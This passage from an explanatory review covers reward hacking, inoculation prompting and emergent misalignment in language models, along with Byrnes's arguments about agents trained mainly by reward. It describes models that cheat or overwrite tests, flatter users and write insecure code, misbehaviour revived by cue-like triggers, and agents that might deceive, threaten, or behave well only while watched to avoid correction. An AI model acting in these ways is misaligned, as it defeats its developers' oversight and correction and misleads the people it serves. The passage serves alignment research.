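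Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the spread. The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with publicly available models. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, those models consistently learned to cheat, but their average misalignment reached only about 4% to 12% in the strongest cases and varied a lot between runs. Yudelson and Ivanov's own two models showed essentially none, though both do become misaligned when they imitate bad examples. The difference may arise because Yudelson and Ivanov never gave their models documents about reward hacking, which may teach a model to treat many separate tricks as one kind of wrongdoing.

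They also tried the reverse of inoculation. Partway through training, they began telling a model that cheating was profoundly unsafe and that it must never do it, while continuing to reward it for cheating. If instructions determine what a reward teaches, this should teach the model to disobey. Cheating dropped briefly, then returned, and the model was no more misaligned than before. This counts against the idea that models always interpret rewards in light of their instructions. However, the model had already learned to cheat before the warning appeared, and its written reasoning never mentioned the warning, so it may have learned to ignore it.

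### The same answers with a different instruction

Two groups published the first detailed studies of inoculation prompting in October 2025. Both trained models to imitate examples, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about reward. They are still useful because they varied the instruction while keeping the answers fixed.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model learned to answer other questions in capitalized Spanish too. When every training example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals. Similarly, a model trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still learned to write insecure code but showed far less misalignment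 on other subjects.

The meaning of the instruction mattered. A prompt describing an assistant whose code often contains subtle errors worked. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors failed, as did a meaningless string of characters. In another test, the researchers first taught a model to speak Spanish when told it was Bob and to write in capitals when told it was Alice. A prompt that relied on one of these facts worked only after this training.

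In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four problems: cheating on programming tests, flattering a user who has made a mistake, rude replies on a discussion site, and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. They found that asking for the unwanted behaviour in training reduced it later, usually with little loss of ability. Instructions on unrelated matters, such as avoiding a particular programming language, worked much worse. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

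Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answer less surprising, so training has less to change. When a model learns by prediction, the push towards an answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 0.01 without an instruction and 0.95 with one, the instruction reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05, and the push is about a twentieth as large. GRPO behaves similarly. If an instruction makes the model cheat in nearly every answer in a group from the start, each of those answers has only a small advantage, and training changes the model less.

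The results also resemble communication, in that the model is like an observer judging an assistant's character from its behaviour. Suppose the observer starts with odds of 1 to 99 that an assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant gives users insecure code half the time, and a decent one does so by mistake 1% of the time. One piece of insecure code multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, which raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 34%. A second raises it to about 96%. If a teacher asks for insecure code to show a class, however, both kinds of assistant would probably provide it, so the odds hardly change. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code that users requested for teaching, and those models seemed well behaved on the usual tests.

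This has the same form as Ho's action-signalling learner and Radkani's account of how people interpret punishment. In both, what someone concludes from an event depends on what else they know about the situation. Nobody has shown that language models perform such a calculation, but the experiments show that the same answers, given the same approval, can teach a model to behave differently in other situations.

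### A habit tied to its context

Thorndike's law of effect suggests another explanation. The law connects a response to a situation, and the instruction is part of the situation. A model might learn "cheat when this sentence is present" without concluding anything about what anyone wants. It would then behave well in tests only because the sentence is missing.

Dubiński and colleagues found a good deal of evidence for this. They trained models on several mixtures of good and bad examples, then asked them ordinary questions with and without a reminder of the bad examples. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

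| Model and bad examples | Without reminder | With reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, poisonous fish recipes as 20% of training | 0% | 4.3% | The question, about making quick money, mentions the maritime industry |
| GPT-4o, insecure code as 90% of training | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | An instruction to answer in a programming format |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good examples | Near 0% | 0.41% | The same instruction |
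| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% | A note that the answer is for a class |

The first three models had no instruction excusing the bad examples, yet most of their misbehaviour occurred in contexts resembling their training. The last result is harder to reconcile with the communication view, because a model that had understood that the insecure code was for a class should not have given sexist answers when asked about gender roles for a class.

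Inoculated models can also respond to the wrong features of a prompt. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as the 90 answers. They trained other copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this almost entirely prevented the behaviour when no instruction was present. With the instruction present, the models identified themselves as Hitler close to 100% of the time. They also did so at a substantial rate when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

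*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with an invented word that marked bad material during an earlier stage of training. Misalignment on questions like those in training rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, and to 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software. Telling the model that the invented word did not apply often still brought out the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal activity they produced in a model. Prompts were most likely to revive the behaviour when they produced activity similar to that during training. This similarity predicted revival better than similarity of wording did.

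Inoculation therefore seems to change what a model does by default more than what it has learned, much as Walker's rats kept running to the water even though they knew where the food was. But a simple habit tied to a sentence can't explain everything, because then the meaningless string and the unrelated instructions should have worked as well as the relevant ones, and they didn't. Most likely, the meaning of an instruction affects how much of the behaviour the model learns to show generally, while whatever it does learn stays tied to cues, and roughly similar cues can trigger it.

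Conditions closer to real reward training weaken the attachment. In reward training, a model practises on answers it wrote itself. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they repeated the instruction in tests, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of other questions, compared with 21.6% for a version trained on another model's wrong answers. Related prompts with different meanings had no effect on the version trained on its own answers. Including written reasoning in the training examples reduced misalignment in another model from 6.3% to 3.1%, possibly because the reasoning explained why the model was giving a wrong answer. These experiments used no reward, so they only suggest why Anthropic's results were better.

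### Agents that learn mainly from reward

All these models first learned from human text. Agents in the "era of experience" that Silver and Sutton describe would depend on it much less, and Byrnes argued in 2025 that these agents would be indifferent to people by default.

In Byrnes's example, someone who sees a man join a queue and come away with ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream. This gives the watcher a reason to queue only if they already want ice cream. Most people also want to fit in and to imitate people they admire. Byrnes thinks these wishes come from inborn social drives, which an agent won't have unless its designers build them in. Without them, it could learn all about human feelings and still treat them only as information, as a hunter uses knowledge of what frightens a deer.

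Language models are different because pretraining turns observation directly into behaviour. A model that learns to predict what a considerate person would write next has also learned to write it. Byrnes therefore takes the friendliness of current models as some evidence that they really are well disposed, though he has reservations. An agent trained mainly by reward might cooperate in the 95% of situations where cooperating benefits it, but he sees no reason to expect it to cooperate in the other 5%.

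Silver and Sutton's fitness reward was an adjustable mixture of signals such as heart rate and steps. Byrnes objects that an agent could raise all those numbers by forcing the user to exercise. Adding the user's approval doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can also get approval by deceiving or threatening people. If every available mixture would lead a capable agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help. Punishing lies has a similar weakness, because designers can only punish the lies they detect.

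Engineers normally deal with such faults by watching for bad behaviour and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work, and to be profitable, until agents can foresee the correction. An agent that doesn't want its designers to change it would then have a reason to behave well while they were watching.

Some readers replied that an agent that constantly cheats is of little use, so developers will have to solve reward hacking before they can build very capable agents. Byrnes agrees that companies can probably use ordinary feedback to train away the lying and cheating seen in current models. He is concerned about agents that can make long-term plans and whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reward. Others answered that success in the situations developers test may not carry over to more extreme ones.

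Humans can be used as evidence for either side. People learn partly from reward, and many of them care about others, so Byrnes thinks a suitable reward probably exists. He suspects that human rewards depend on people's thoughts, such as whether they deserve the admiration they are getting, as well as their actions. One reader argued that people's concern for the real world comes from evolution and culture, and that an agent learning only from its own rewards would end up caring about the rewards instead. Byrnes replied that evolution works partly by shaping what people find rewarding, and that people can refuse a drug even when they know how pleasurable it is.

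Turner's argument also makes Byrnes's conclusion less certain. If reward strengthens the computations that were active when it arrived, an agent rewarded while helping people might come to value helping, but it might equally come to value appearing to help, and the reward alone wouldn't distinguish the two. The experiments on cheating models can't settle this, because all those models had learned from human text first.

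Byrnes has proposed making reward design its own research field. The choice of reward matters a great deal, since AlphaZero would have become superb at losing if it had received −1 for a win and +1 for a loss. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on choosing the reward, and the rest is about how to maximise it. He sees a similar neglect in neuroscience, which has studied how reward changes the brain much more than what the brain treats as rewarding. He wants researchers to find out how the reward system produces compassion and a wish to follow norms, and to look for something comparable that would work in a machine.

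One critic doubted that any single number, however carefully designed, would be safe for a powerful system to pursue, and thought that pretraining and the environment an agent learns in deserve as much attention as the reward. Turner advises researchers to stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and to ask instead which computations a given schedule of rewards will strengthen.

### Choosing between reward and other kinds of teaching

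Developers need reward most when they can recognise success but can't demonstrate it, as with most of the proofs that AlphaProof practised on. Reward also helps make an agent reliable enough to finish long tasks, and helps correct it when the people who provided its examples were less capable than it could become.

When developers can say or show what they want, an example or a written correction usually conveys more than a score and is less likely to teach the wrong lesson. But examples have risks too. Khalifa and Khan's result means that developers should check worked solutions for cheating before using them, even if nearly all of them are honest.

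The most direct remedy for a known loophole in a reward is to close it, and preventing cheating was one of the measures that worked in Anthropic's study. Developers can also try to detect cheating and penalise it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares such penalties with inoculation prompting in a small model that could overwrite its tests or earn reward by flattering patients. The best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole.

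When closing a loophole is impractical, developers should at least make their instructions match what they reward. If they reward only passing the visible tests, they can tell the model that passing them is the task. If they ask for good code but reward something else, the model may learn to ignore what they ask for.

Developers have to know which behaviour they are trying to contain to write such an instruction. *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* suggests that inoculation may be no better than other changes to training when they have only a general idea. The instruction also has to bring out the behaviour, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that many didn't, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. Developers can limit the instruction to the bad examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that missing some of these lets more of the unwanted behaviour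 through, but that including a few good examples by mistake does little harm. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of their six models more willing to misbehave when asked, and that the effect of inoculation may wear off with longer training.

Developers also need to test a trained model in settings that resemble its training, since a model that answers chat questions well may still misbehave when writing code. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess which cues to test.

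Pretraining affects what a model learns from rewards, because it gives the model ideas about what cheating is, who does it and when it is allowed. Those ideas can make a reward for cheating more harmful, as may have happened in Anthropic's experiment. They also make it possible to limit the harm with a sentence of explanation, which an agent that had learned from reward alone would not understand.
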